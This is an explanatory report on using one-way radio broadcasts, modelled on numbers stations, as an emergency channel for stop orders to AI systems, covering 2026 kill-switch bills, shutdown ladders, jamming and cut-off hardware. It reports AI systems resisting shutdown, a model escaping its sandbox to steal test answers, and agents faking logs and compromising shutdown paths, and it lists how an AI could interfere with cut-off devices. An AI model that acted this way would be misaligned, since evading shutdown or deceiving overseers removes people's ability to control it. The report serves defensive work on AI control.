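# One-way radio broadcast as an emergency control path to AI systems, and what it cannot confirm about receipt

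## When a stop order to AI systems would need a path outside the internet

A one-way broadcast goes from one sender to many receivers that cannot reply over the same channel. AM and FM radio work this way, and so do numbers stations, the shortwave stations that read out or key coded groups of figures for intelligence agents. A new numbers station came on the air on the first day of the 2026 Iran war. The same technique could in principle be used to control AI systems in an emergency. A station would transmit a stop order, a message telling a receiver to halt, throttle or disconnect an AI system, and equipment next to the system would receive it and act on it. No such path appears to be in service, so anyone designing or assessing one has to reason from radio systems with other purposes and from proposals for shutting AI down.

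Engineers call a control path out-of-band when it runs separately from the network that the controlled system normally uses. A radio link to a server that otherwise takes its commands over the internet is out-of-band. A second internet connection from another provider is only partly out-of-band, since both connections may run through the same cable. A one-way broadcast lacks an acknowledgement, a message from the receiver confirming that the order arrived. An acknowledgement needs a return path, which is any route, radio or otherwise, that can carry it back to the sender. Control over the internet normally has both. A server that receives a shutdown command replies over the same connection, and an operator who gets no reply knows to try something else.

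Giving that up is a real cost, so the need for radio has to come from situations in which the ordinary route fails.

### How a stop order reaches an AI system now

The largest commercial models run in data centres that their developers own or rent. Users reach them over the internet, and the developer's staff can close off access or halt the servers from their desks. A government that wants such a model stopped only has to reach the developer. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a method for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and suspended the models for everybody, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).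 The department lifted the controls later that month. Representative Ted Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, complained that officials had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument", but his complaint was about legal powers. Communication was not a problem, because officials were dealing with a company that cooperated and suspended the models through its own network, and anyone with an account could see that the models had gone.

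Leased servers are harder to reach with a stop order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, notes that serving a model (running it for users) takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. A firm may license a model from its developer and run it in a colocation data centre, a building where many customers rent space or capacity. A stop order then has to reach that firm or the building's operator, because the developer may have no control over the system.

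Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, and a person who runs a downloaded copy at home has no provider who could switch it off. An order can reach only the owner, by telephone, post or a visit. Vehicles and robots do some of their computing on board and connect to the manufacturer over a mobile data link. If that link goes down, the manufacturer can't send anything, and the machine does whatever its designers programmed it to do when it loses the signal.

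### Three kinds of blackout

The simplest case is an accidental network failure, such as one caused by a cut cable, a faulty software update or a storm. The AI systems it cuts off are probably behaving as usual, so a stop order would be necessary only if a separate emergency coincided with the failure or if an AI system had itself damaged the network. Such failures also tend to leave other ways to deliver the order, such as using another carrier or sending a technician to the site. A broadcast would save time but would seldom be the only option.

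In a state shutdown, a government orders the country's internet providers to cut service, for instance during unrest or a war. The officials who ordered it can reverse it or exempt the line to a particular data centre, so they have little need for radio to reach AI systems at home. A foreign company with servers or vehicles in the country, however, loses its link to them and has no authority to restore it. It would have to send its stop order across the border without help from anyone on the other side, which is roughly how intelligence services use numbers stations.

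In the third kind, an authority orders a disconnection to stop an AI system from copying itself elsewhere or acting on other machines. Michael Vermeer's 2025 analysis for RAND, an American research institute, includes an internet shutdown among the global options against a rogue AI. Colgan and colleagues discuss a smaller version, in which the authorities compel network companies to cut off a particular facility. At either scale, the disconnection works only if it is complete, because one open path is enough for the AI system to get out.

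But a shutdown command and the reply confirming it are also network traffic, so an authority that blocks all traffic to and from a group of machines also blocks its ordinary means of switching them off and finding out whether they are off. It could leave a single line open for control, but that line would be the obvious target for the AI system to attack. In the other two kinds of blackout, losing the control route is a side effect that engineers can work to reduce, whereas a complete containment disconnection necessarily cuts that route.

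A one-way broadcast suits this case better than the others. A radio receiver can take in an order without giving the AI system a transmitter, so the lack of a reply, a drawback in the other cases, helps with containment here. This is an inference from how receivers work, and it depends on controlling the receiver's other connections.

A stop order may not need a path outside the internet if the authorities can send it before cutting the network. They should do so where they know which machines are involved and the operator cooperates, and they may then not need to cut the network at all. Cutting it becomes attractive when that attempt has failed, or when nobody knows where all the copies are. Even then, if the system is truly isolated in one building, it seems that stopping it can wait until somebody arrives by car. The case for waiting is weaker for robots and vehicles, which can do physical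 harm without a network, and for a regional or global shutdown, in which hospitals, banks and everyone else are waiting for the connection to return.

It also assumes the isolation is real. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under evaluation broke out of its sandbox, a closed test environment without internet access. By Lieu's account, it took tens of thousands of actions and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find the answers to its test. OpenAI had chosen and built that sandbox in advance, and network companies rushing to carry out an unrehearsed order would probably do worse.

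A separate control path could matter even when the internet is working normally. Colgan and colleagues observe that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) might compromise the computers through which a shutdown order would execute, or feed its operators false monitoring data. The operator's command would then never take effect, and the operator might receive a forged confirmation. If the order could also arrive through a radio receiver on separate hardware, the agent would have to defeat that too. Broadcast is only one way to build a separate path. For a dozen large data centres, dedicated telephone lines and people on site would probably work better. Broadcast is more useful when the recipients are too many or too scattered to call one by one.

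### What the 2026 proposals would require

Days after the sandbox incident, Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The House lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on July 23. The details below follow the text on Lieu's website, which is dated July 13.

The bill would cover AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, together with their affiliates. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, could revise both definitions every year. Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend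 particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would write the rule for this requirement and would also have to consider milder steps, such as throttling a model or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup.

The power to issue a stop order would belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The definition takes in:

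- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

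The bill has no rule on how an order must be sent. Its drafters seem to have assumed that the government and the company can talk to each other. After receiving an order, the company must, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify this by audit, remote data, on-site inspection or other forensic review. All of this depends on a return path, and in a blackout only the inspectors would be sure to have one. If Congress passed the bill, the department could still address the channel in its annual rule on shutdown capability or in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days.

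A broadcast path built on this law would also have a coverage problem, because the law would not apply to most of the machines that would be hardest to reach one by one. The companies above the revenue threshold are few and easy to find. A business that runs a powerful model purely for its own use falls outside the definition because it does not offer the model to anyone, and the bill exempts operators whose systems serve only personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

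California has taken a similar approach. Governor Gavin Newsom's September order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), refers in its recitals to AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that the order revived a kill-switch idea from a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The order asked experts to consider a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), but did not itself require one. The resulting recommendations, which appeared on November 18 in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and give the state authority to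 order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. As the announcement summarises them, the recommendations do not specify a channel for delivering a shutdown order.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET), divides possible shutdowns into intervention levels, from chips and buildings up to the software and communications that let an AI system act. Each level has an intervention owner, the party with technical control over the switch, who need not be the developer. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole site. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may take several broad actions at once and more coordination among their owners.

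Whoever issues an order must therefore match the incident to the right switch. Feldgoise and colleagues ask, among other things, how to contact the switch's owner and how to verify the result. A broadcast makes contact easier, since the sender needs no address or telephone number for an owner who already has a receiver, but it makes verification harder. It also tends to affect systems broadly unless each order specifies which receivers should obey.

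### Six ways to stop a system, and how each may fail

Colgan and colleagues rank the available responses from the most precise to the most costly. They focus on the last, electrical power, but the ranking is also a good test of how much a new communication path would help.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The AI system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
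| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from the network; withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
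| 5 | Compelled disconnection from the network | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operators | Many private parties have to act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The white paper illustrates the ladder with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer would receive a stop order but could not carry it out, because it has no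 control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

Most of the failures on the ladder come from ignorance, unwillingness or a lack of legal power, and a radio transmitter would fix none of these. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a rogue system's power quickly, and that if private firms do not act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts. A broadcast order would need the same authority. The researchers also criticize current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. The House bill's lack of a channel rule is consistent with that criticism.

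On the fourth rung, the word "unreachable" does concern communication. A broadcast could solve the case of a data centre whose operator would obey but cannot be contacted. On the third rung, a broadcast could reach copies that the developer cannot, but only if somebody had already fitted those machines with receivers, which is unlikely for a machine that an agent has rented through an account it created itself. On the sixth, the white paper mentions two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid. A receiver that opened a switch between the generators and the servers would cut off that backup power, but installing it would require the operator's consent, or a legal mandate, long before the emergency.

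Speed is the better argument for broadcasting. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly set themselves up elsewhere, and they concede that some agents apparently can. Shutting down one site after another will probably fail against an agent that moves faster than officials can find it. A broadcast reaches every receiver in range at almost the same moment.

### The proposal for a worldwide radio signal

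An older and much more sweeping plan centers on acting on every machine simultaneously. In *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) want to make it possible to kill artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans. They assume an adversary that could be present on any digital device, alter any software and steal any encryption key that an ordinary processor handles, which would make software on the device useless as a safeguard. They would therefore put signal-receiving hardware on all devices and move security functions into "watchdogs", separate components that the main processor cannot read or change.

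One of these components is the Kill ASI Switch, which has three possible triggers: a worldwide radio broadcast, a signal over the internet, or the absence of an "All-OK" signal that a local component should receive regularly. The first two are commands, so an adversary can defeat them by blocking them. Blocking the All-OK signal, however, causes the shutdown. Offline licences work on the same principle. They are signed permissions that expire, and an AI chip without a valid one will not run or slows down. Combining the triggers is sensible because an adversary that jammed the radio frequency with noise would block the radio command, but if the All-OK signal used the same frequency, the jamming would itself switch the devices off.

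After the trigger, a device enters what the authors call ASI Safe Mode. The watchdog hardware can remove the AI's code and then use the device as a decoy to detect network activity from any copies that survive nearby. The authors intend the owner to notice no difference. They also want an order to be able to end one AI entity and spare others.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would make the kill feature mandatory on new devices in every country, add it to older ones where possible, and permit the destruction of devices without it in an existential emergency. They acknowledge that old computers and storage media are a problem. They also think the AI's easiest countermove would be political, because it could persuade people to turn the feature off voluntarily. The agents that prompted the 2026 bills run on servers that somebody owns and pays for, so they are very different from this kind of adversary.

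A designer could keep the three triggers and drop most of the rest, for instance by requiring receivers only at sites above a certain amount of computing power. A government could plausibly enforce that requirement, but it would not cover the home computers and small leased servers where a fast-moving agent might hide. Even this smaller version would need engineering that is missing from the 2021 description of the switch, which gives no frequency, transmitter power or message format and includes no step in which a device reports that the signal arrived.

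## How numbers stations work, and which broadcast bands could carry a stop order

Numbers station operators have had to choose a frequency, power level and message format, and hobbyists have logged their broadcasts for decades.

### A message from call-up to decoding

On 1 May 2026, a Morse station that listeners call M12 began transmitting at 08:00 UTC on 13,961 kHz. ENIGMA 2000 (2026), a British-based group that logs these stations, printed the whole message in its July newsletter. For two minutes the station repeated its call-up, which was 925 three times followed by a 1. The 925 probably identifies the recipient, so everybody else can stop listening, and the 1 presumably means that there is one message. The station then sent the pair 5891 149 twice. The 5891 presumably identifies the message or the key that opens it, and the 149 is the number of five-figure groups to follow, so an agent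 can tell whether any are missing. The station then sent the groups, beginning 38415 15251, and ended with a string of zeros. It repeated everything at 08:20 on 12,201 kHz and at 08:40 on 10,597 kHz.

The agent must already have the timetable, since there is no way to ask for it. Many broadcasts hold no message. E11, a station with an English voice, appears nine times on 7,377 kHz in the group's main log for May and June, and only two of those broadcasts contained a message. The empty ones are still useful, because an agent who hears one knows that the station is working and that the broadcast carried no order, whereas an agent who hears nothing may have missed one.

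To read the groups, the agent needs a one-time pad, a list of random digits shared only with the sender. To encrypt STOP, the sender replaces each letter with its two-digit position in the alphabet, giving 19 20 15 16, and appends two zeros to make two groups of five. The sender then writes the next ten digits of the pad underneath and adds each column without carrying, so that 9 + 8 gives 7.

| Step | First group | Second group |
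|---|---|---|
| STOP in figures | 1 9 2 0 1 | 5 1 6 0 0 |
| Figures from the pad | 4 8 3 7 5 | 9 0 6 2 4 |
| Groups on the air | 5 7 5 7 6 | 4 1 2 2 4 |

The agent subtracts the same pad digits from the broadcast groups, adding ten wherever a result is negative, and recovers the word STOP. The sender and the agent then destroy that part of the pad.

An eavesdropper could try every possible key and still learn nothing. The key 34566 59224 turns the same broadcast into WAIT, other keys turn it into every other four-letter word, and the figures give no reason to prefer any of them. Grey Dynamics' *Number Stations* gives an example with letters, in which one key encrypts HELLO as AZYLD and another decrypts AZYLD as EQUAL. (The second key printed there is wrong and should be WJELS.) Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that this secrecy is perfect if the key is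 random, at least as long as the message, secret and never reused.

A stop order to AI systems needs proof that it is genuine more than it needs secrecy, and a one-time pad doesn't supply that proof. Someone who guesses that 57576 41224 means STOP can subtract the plaintext to recover the key, then use the same key to send WAIT to any receiver that hasn't yet heard the original. As with a numbers station, somebody has to give every recipient a timetable, a frequency list and a key before the first broadcast.

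### What the Cuban spy trials established

Governments almost never admit to running numbers stations, so the best evidence that agents obeyed them comes from American courts. In the Cuban Five case, which ended in convictions in 2001, prosecutors said that Cuban agents in Florida had copied numbers from a Havana station, Atención, on hand-held Sony receivers and typed them into laptops for decoding. FBI agents had entered one spy's apartment in 1995, copied the decoding program, and used it to read the messages. One order forbade two agents to fly with Brothers to the Rescue, an exile group, on four days in February 1996. Cuban fighters shot down two of the group's aircraft on the first of those days.

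Ana Belén Montes, a senior Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, and Walter Kendall Myers, a former State Department official, also took instructions from Cuba by shortwave. The FBI arrested Montes in 2001, prosecutors charged Myers in 2009, and both pleaded guilty.

These cases show that one-way radio can deliver orders that people decode and act on. They also show that the method is weak at the receiving end, where the FBI could copy the program and didn't have to break the cipher. A stop-order receiver would also hold keys, in a building that the sender doesn't control.

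### Why shortwave travels so far, and why it comes and goes

Shortwave runs from about 3 to 30 MHz. Sunlight strips electrons from gas in the upper atmosphere, creating the ionosphere, a set of electrified layers between about 60 km and several hundred km above the ground. The free electrons bend a radio wave as it climbs. If they are dense enough for its frequency, the wave curves back down and returns to Earth up to about 4,000 km away, where the ground or sea can reflect it up for another hop.

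For a wave going straight up, the highest frequency that returns is roughly 9√N hertz, where N is the number of free electrons per cubic metre. A daytime density of 10¹² gives 9 MHz, and a typical night density, a tenth of that, gives a little under 3 MHz. A wave that meets the layer at a slant needs less bending, so the limit rises. In the simplest model, the limit is divided by the cosine of the wave's angle from the vertical, which at 70 degrees nearly triples it, to about 8 MHz at night.

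Usable frequencies also have a lower limit by day, when the bottom layer of the ionosphere absorbs the lower frequencies. That layer disappears after sunset, so operators use high frequencies by day and low ones by night. They also adjust both for the season and the eleven-year solar cycle. M12's 08:00 slot moved from 13,961 kHz in May to 14,382 kHz in June. A strong solar flare can block shortwave across the daylit side of the Earth for minutes or hours, and changing frequency within the band doesn't fully protect against that.

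The bending also leaves a gap in coverage, called the skip zone. The part of the signal that follows the ground fades within about 100 km, and the part that goes up may not come down until hundreds of kilometres further on. Receivers in between pick up little or nothing. A country that wanted to reach its own data centres by shortwave would need a different station from one built to reach another continent, with lower frequencies and antennas that transmit almost straight up.

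Listening requires no transmission. *How the Iran war has seen the return of Cold War spycraft* (2026) compares the sender to a lighthouse, which cannot detect who is watching from the sea. The comparison is nearly exact, except that many receivers leak a faint signal from their tuning circuits. The British security service MI5 used this leakage to hunt for Soviet agents' radios during the Cold War, but it could do so only from nearby. A phone or satellite terminal reveals its presence by transmitting whenever it connects.

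### The station that appeared with the Iran war

V32, a Persian-language station, came on the air at 18:00 UTC on 28 February 2026, about 12 hours after the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Members of Priyom, a group of radio enthusiasts, caught it within the first minute, according to the group's log, *V32*. A man read out numbers on 7910 kHz for 20 minutes. From 2 March each transmission contained six messages, and by 3 March the station was transmitting twice a day, at 02:00 and 18:00 UTC, with the second transmission repeating the first. Both hours fall in darkness in Tehran, which suits a frequency just under 8 MHz.

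By 18 March the format had settled. Each message opened with the word *tavajjoh*, "attention", three times, followed by two header groups and 181 five-digit groups. A pause brought each message to exactly 20 minutes, and a full transmission took two hours. Because the number and length of the messages never changed, an outsider couldn't tell how much of the traffic was real.

Jamming, which means transmitting noise on a frequency to drown out the real signal, began on 4 March. Grey Dynamics found that the bubbling noise was identical to the noise on the frequencies of Radio Farda, the Persian service of the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL). This match is the main reason for thinking that Iran was responsible. V32 stopped transmitting and then resumed on 7842 kHz, on 6 March according to Priyom's log and on 7 March according to the May newsletter of ENIGMA 2000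 (2026). Jamming continued on the old frequency at the scheduled hours until 9 March, and began on the new one on 16 March. When V32 returned to 7910 kHz on 18 March, the jamming moved there during the same transmission. On 20 March a second source of interference appeared, a steady tone that nobody has identified.

The regular broadcasts ended after 25 March. Listeners have since heard V32 at such low power that they can't make out the figures. In July ENIGMA 2000's editor reported hearing little of it and wondered whether it was still running.

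The station's location is better established than its operator. RFE/RL reported that the first direction-finding placed it somewhere between northern Italy and the Netherlands. Priyom later narrowed this to a shortwave site on a US military base at Böblingen, near Stuttgart, a finding that heise online's *New number station for spies reportedly located in Germany* also reported. Listeners traced background beeps in the first days of broadcasts to American-made L3Harris military radios. Crypto Museum describes the beeps as the standard warning that the operator is transmitting without encryption.

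Not everybody accepts that the transmitter is in Böblingen. ENIGMA 2000's editor considered Cyprus and Greece, partly because signals there were strong. *V32 the “Farsi” numbers station* likewise reports strong reception in Greece, Cyprus and the Middle East, and much weaker reception in western Europe. That pattern doesn't count against Böblingen, because the signal from a German transmitter aimed at Iran would tend to skip over nearby countries.

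The operator's identity has only been inferred. Priyom considers the CIA the prime candidate but labels this as speculation, while The National (2026) quotes the group as naming the United States and Israel. Akin Fernandez, who compiled a well-known collection of numbers-station recordings, argued in The Debrief's *A mysterious signal began transmitting as the Iran war erupted* that Iran was probably transmitting and the United States jamming. The German location and the sound of the jammer make that hard to believe. Fernandez also told The National that the operator probably had a big transmitter of the kind only states own. That needn't conflict with the beeps, since a portable military radio can feed a large amplifier.

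Grey Dynamics also suggests that V32 may have been a psychological operation meant to make the Iranian authorities fear nonexistent spies. The station had no parallel frequencies and did not repeat its groups within a message, so a real agent would easily have missed some, which supports this theory. A long message on 7 March counts against it, because it may have made up for a missed day. Listeners have also puzzled over the English words "specially" and "specifically" among the Persian figures. Hackaday's *Spy Tech* guesses that the words were missing from a codebook, and Crypto Museum guesses that they marked figures for a particular recipient, but neither explanation would establish whether anyone was listening.

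A transmitter about 3,700 km from Tehran put a readable signal into the region while Iran's internet was shut off, which is the useful result for a stop order. Greenall (2026), in *V32 Persian/Farsi Numbers Station*, recorded the signal through a remotely controlled receiver in Israel on 13 March and found it very strong through another in Athens three days later. Neither receiver was in Iran, but the jamming suggests that the signal was audible there too, because there would be no point in jamming a station that nobody could hear.

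No one has proven that any agent received V32, decoded it or acted on it. An ordinary broadcaster gets letters from listeners and confirms their reception with QSL cards, but V32's intended listeners, if there were any, had strong reasons not to write.

### What the jamming implies for a stop order

A jammer succeeds where its noise reaches the receiver strongly enough, compared with the wanted signal, to make the message unreadable, so the same jammer can block a broadcast in one city but not in another. Reporters Without Borders' *Media blackout in Iran* announced a Persian shortwave service on 9770 kHz during the war. JURIST's *Iran accused of interfering with independent Farsi radio broadcasts* reports that interference later hit another of the service's frequencies, 15,500 kHz, and that Reporters Without Borders found the broadcast distorted in some regions and completely blocked in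 others. Timing also matters. On 16 March, Greenall heard the bubble noise on V32's frequency until a minute before the broadcast and none once the voice had started, though Priyom logged jamming of at least part of the same transmission.

A shortwave jammer can reach distant receivers because its noise, like the broadcast, bounces off the ionosphere. A listener in Texas heard a jammer start at 02:00 UTC on 6 March, according to the forum thread *V32 (Farsi Numbers Station) 7910 USB 0200 UTC 3 Mar 2026* (power_the_tower and tiNG, 2026).

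The jammer took four days to respond to V32's first appearance and about ten to find its second frequency. A stop order that takes seconds would be over long before then if its frequency were new to the jammer. But after 18 March the jammer responded immediately, and it had already shown that it could wait on a known frequency at a known hour. Thousands of stop-order receivers would all need the frequency list, so an opponent who bought or stole one receiver would have it too. It seems safer to assume that the list is public and to make it long, spread over bands that one jammer can't jam at the same time.

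Law offers little protection against jamming. The rules of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio, prohibit it, but the Broadcasting Board of Governors, which then oversaw US international broadcasting, cited those rules in *Board Condemns Jamming of Broadcasts to Iran* (2012) while jamming was under way.

### Longwave, shortwave, FM, television and satellite

The time needed to send an order is its length in bits divided by the data rate. A thousand bits, or 125 bytes, is enough for a command, an address, a date and a compact digital signature.

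Spoken figures are by far the slowest. One decimal figure carries about 3.3 bits, so 1,000 bits need 302 figures. V32 read 183 groups, or 915 figures, in 20 minutes. At that pace the order takes 396 seconds, or 6.6 minutes. For the other bands, the table assumes rates from existing services:

- 200 bits per second for longwave, as in Europe's longwave system for switching electrical loads;
- 75 bits per second for shortwave data, a slow setting on military modems that survives noise and fading;
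- 730 bits per second for FM, which is what remains for data, after error checking, in the signal that makes a car radio display a station's name;
- 19.4 million bits per second for a US digital television channel and 30 million for a satellite television channel.

| Band | Range of one transmitter | Time for 1,000 bits | Receiving antenna | Indoor reception | Ease of jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
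| Longwave | Several hundred km, sometimes over 1,000 | 5 s | Small ferrite rod | Good in houses, poor near noisy electronics | Hard over a wide area, easy close to the receiver |
| Shortwave, spoken | Thousands of km, with gaps | 6.6 min | Whip or several metres of wire | Fair near a window, poor in steel buildings | Possible from another continent |
| Shortwave, data | Thousands of km, with gaps | 13 s | Whip or several metres of wire | Fair near a window, poor in steel buildings | Possible from another continent |
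| FM | 50 to 100 km | 1.4 s | Short whip or wire | Usually good | Easy in one town, laborious across a country |
| Digital television | 50 to 100 km | 0.05 ms | Rooftop or small indoor aerial | Uneven | Easy in one town, laborious across a country |
| Satellite television | A continent or more | 0.03 ms, plus 0.25 s of travel | Dish with a clear view of the satellite | None without an outdoor dish | One strong ground station can block the whole footprint |

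These times are lower bounds because an FM station also has to send its own name and traffic news, a television channel adds processing delays, and any sensible sender would repeat the order. Three copies at 75 bits per second take 40 seconds. Except when the order is sent as spoken figures, every band is fast enough to deliver it before a technician could drive to the site, so the choice should depend on coverage and resistance to jamming.

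Satellite broadcasting has a serious weakness, though it looks the best in theory. A television satellite relays whatever signal it receives, so a jammer that points a dish at it can drown out the programme for everybody below. *Iranian Jamming Disrupts U.S. International Broadcasting Across Several Continents* (Broadcasting Board of Governors, 2012) reports that interference with Persian-language programmes in October 2012 also disrupted other American broadcasts from Morocco to Indonesia. The satellite operator Eutelsat confirmed that the source was inside Iran. A national FM order needs hundreds of transmitters, but a jammer would have to be near each of them, or near each receiver.

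Longwave seems well suited to covering a single country because its signal follows the ground, works day and night, and has no skip zone on the scale of shortwave's. But broadcasters are abandoning it. A contributor to ENIGMA 2000's July newsletter reports that the BBC's longwave transmitter at Droitwich, on 198 kHz, shut down in late June 2026, and that people in some remote places complained that FM and digital radio reached them less reliably. A government that wanted to send a stop order on longwave would soon have to pay for the masts itself.

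The receiver's location matters as much. A data centre is a metal-clad building full of electrical noise, so a receiver for any band would need an antenna on the roof and a cable down to the equipment. With a roof antenna, indoor reception hardly matters, and a site could have both a dish and a longwave antenna. Cars usually have an FM antenna already. A computer in a flat has no antenna, and its owner would have to cooperate in fitting one. A company trying to reach its machines in another country without that country's help would mostly be unable to use FM or ground-based television, which leaves shortwave, satellite and, near a border, longwave.

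### Sending the same order on several frequencies

The US Air Force deals with the unreliability of shortwave on a larger scale. Its High Frequency Global Communications System links about 13 ground stations around the world. The system's best-known traffic includes Emergency Action Messages, which are short coded orders to American strategic forces. An operator reads each message twice in the phonetic alphabet. Several stations transmit it at the same time on several frequencies, commonly including 4724, 8992, 11,175 and 15,016 kHz. These cover both night-time and daytime conditions, so a bomber crew that can't hear one frequency has a fair chance of hearing another. The network can also carry two-way calls, but a related kind of message opens with an instruction not to answer.

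Many of the messages have only 30 letters and digits, so they can hold at most about 155 bits. This is enough because the recipients already have the codes needed to interpret them. A stop order could be just as short if it only had to select one action from a list stored in the receiver, although proving its origin would make it longer.

How much repetition helps depends on what causes the failures. If a message has a 60 percent chance of getting through on each of three frequencies, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one transmission succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. In the July logs, a London listener to XPA2, a station that sends its figures as tones, found two of the three frequencies unusable on 12 May and the third weak but readable. The logs also show that on 29 June a fault left M14, a Morse station, sending an empty carrier for 15 minutes on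 10,243 kHz, but the message had already gone out on 12,211 kHz at 05:00, and both frequencies carried it the next day. Hobbyists recorded these results, probably far from where the agents were, but the operators must be counting on the same pattern, in which one transmission gets through when others fail.

Repeats of a stop order on several shortwave frequencies may not fail independently. A solar flare can block every daytime shortwave frequency at once, an opponent with the frequency list can try to jam them all, and an unplugged antenna blocks every repeat. For this reason, the armed forces also use satellites, landlines, relay aircraft and very low frequencies that reach submarines. The equivalent for AI systems would be two or three unrelated bands, such as longwave and satellite. A second band would probably improve reliability more than another shortwave frequency.

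### From the order-giver's desk to the transmitter

V32 broadcast into an internet blackout, but its transmitter was apparently in Germany, where the internet was working. Its broadcasts therefore don't show whether a sender could transmit an order when its own network is down, as it would be in a regional or global shutdown.

That is a problem because much of modern broadcasting runs on the internet. Studios commonly send programmes to their transmitters over internet-type data links, engineers switch transmitters on and off remotely, and many sites have no staff. An official could email an approved stop order to a broadcaster and find that it never reached the transmitter. An AI agent that had broken into the broadcaster's network could also hold the order back or alter it. Even secret operations use ordinary computers. On 7 and 9 March, Windows 10 notification sounds went out on V32's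 frequency among the numbers, and the 7 March broadcast broke off.

A designer therefore has to trace the order through each step. The official must be able to approve it and attach the proof of origin on a computer that has never been online. A dedicated line, a point-to-point radio link, or a person with a memory stick then has to carry it to the transmitter. A telephone call is a poor substitute for a dedicated line, because most telephone networks now use the same kind of equipment as the internet. The equipment that feeds the transmitter must accept the order locally, and the site needs a generator and fuel.

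It would be simpler to keep prepared orders in a safe at each transmitter, so that the official only has to send a short code to release one. But this would require staff at each transmitter, and staff make mistakes. On 26 May, M14's operator seems to have selected the wrong mode, failed several times to send the message on the first frequency, and sent it on the second about 20 minutes later. That operator had a working routine, whereas a stop-order station might go years without a real order. Its staff would therefore need regular drills, with the internet connection physically unplugged at the official's desk and at every transmitter.

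## Connecting the receiver to something that can stop the AI system

A radio receiver only turns a signal into sound or data. For a stop order to work with nobody on site, the receiver has to trigger a cut-off device, which is the hardware or software that stops the AI system.

The simplest connection is a relay. When the receiver accepts an order, the relay opens or closes a pair of metal contacts, which operates the cut-off device. The contacts carry no data, so a compromised server can't use the wire to attack the receiver, but they can only convey on or off. An order to throttle one model and leave another running needs a data cable, which an attacker has more ways to exploit.

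### Six candidates for the cut-off device

CSET's levels and the Brown ladder sort shutdowns by who acts and where, but a designer also needs a component that a small receiver can operate. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems resisted shutdown, so the receiver should operate the equipment around the model rather than rely on the model to comply. The times below are rough estimates for typical equipment.

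| Cut-off device | Time to act | What else stops | Who controls it | How the AI system could interfere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that runs the model | About a second | Little or nothing | Developer or deployer | Easily, if it can run commands on the same server |
| Server's management controller | Seconds | Every program on the server | Server's owner or data centre operator | Through a flaw in the controller or a stolen password |
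| Security processor on the AI chip | Under a second, if the maker adds the function | All work on that chip | Chip maker, through its firmware | By blocking the order on its way to the chip |
| Network switch | Under a second | Connections of everyone behind the switch | Data centre operator, tenant or carrier | With a stolen password, or through another connection |
| Power breakers | Under a second, if they sit after the backup supply | Everything on the circuit | Data centre operator | Hardly at all with direct wiring |
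| Vehicle's drive system | Up to a minute for a safe stop | The journey, and perhaps other traffic | Manufacturer and owner | Easily, if one computer both drives and stops the vehicle |

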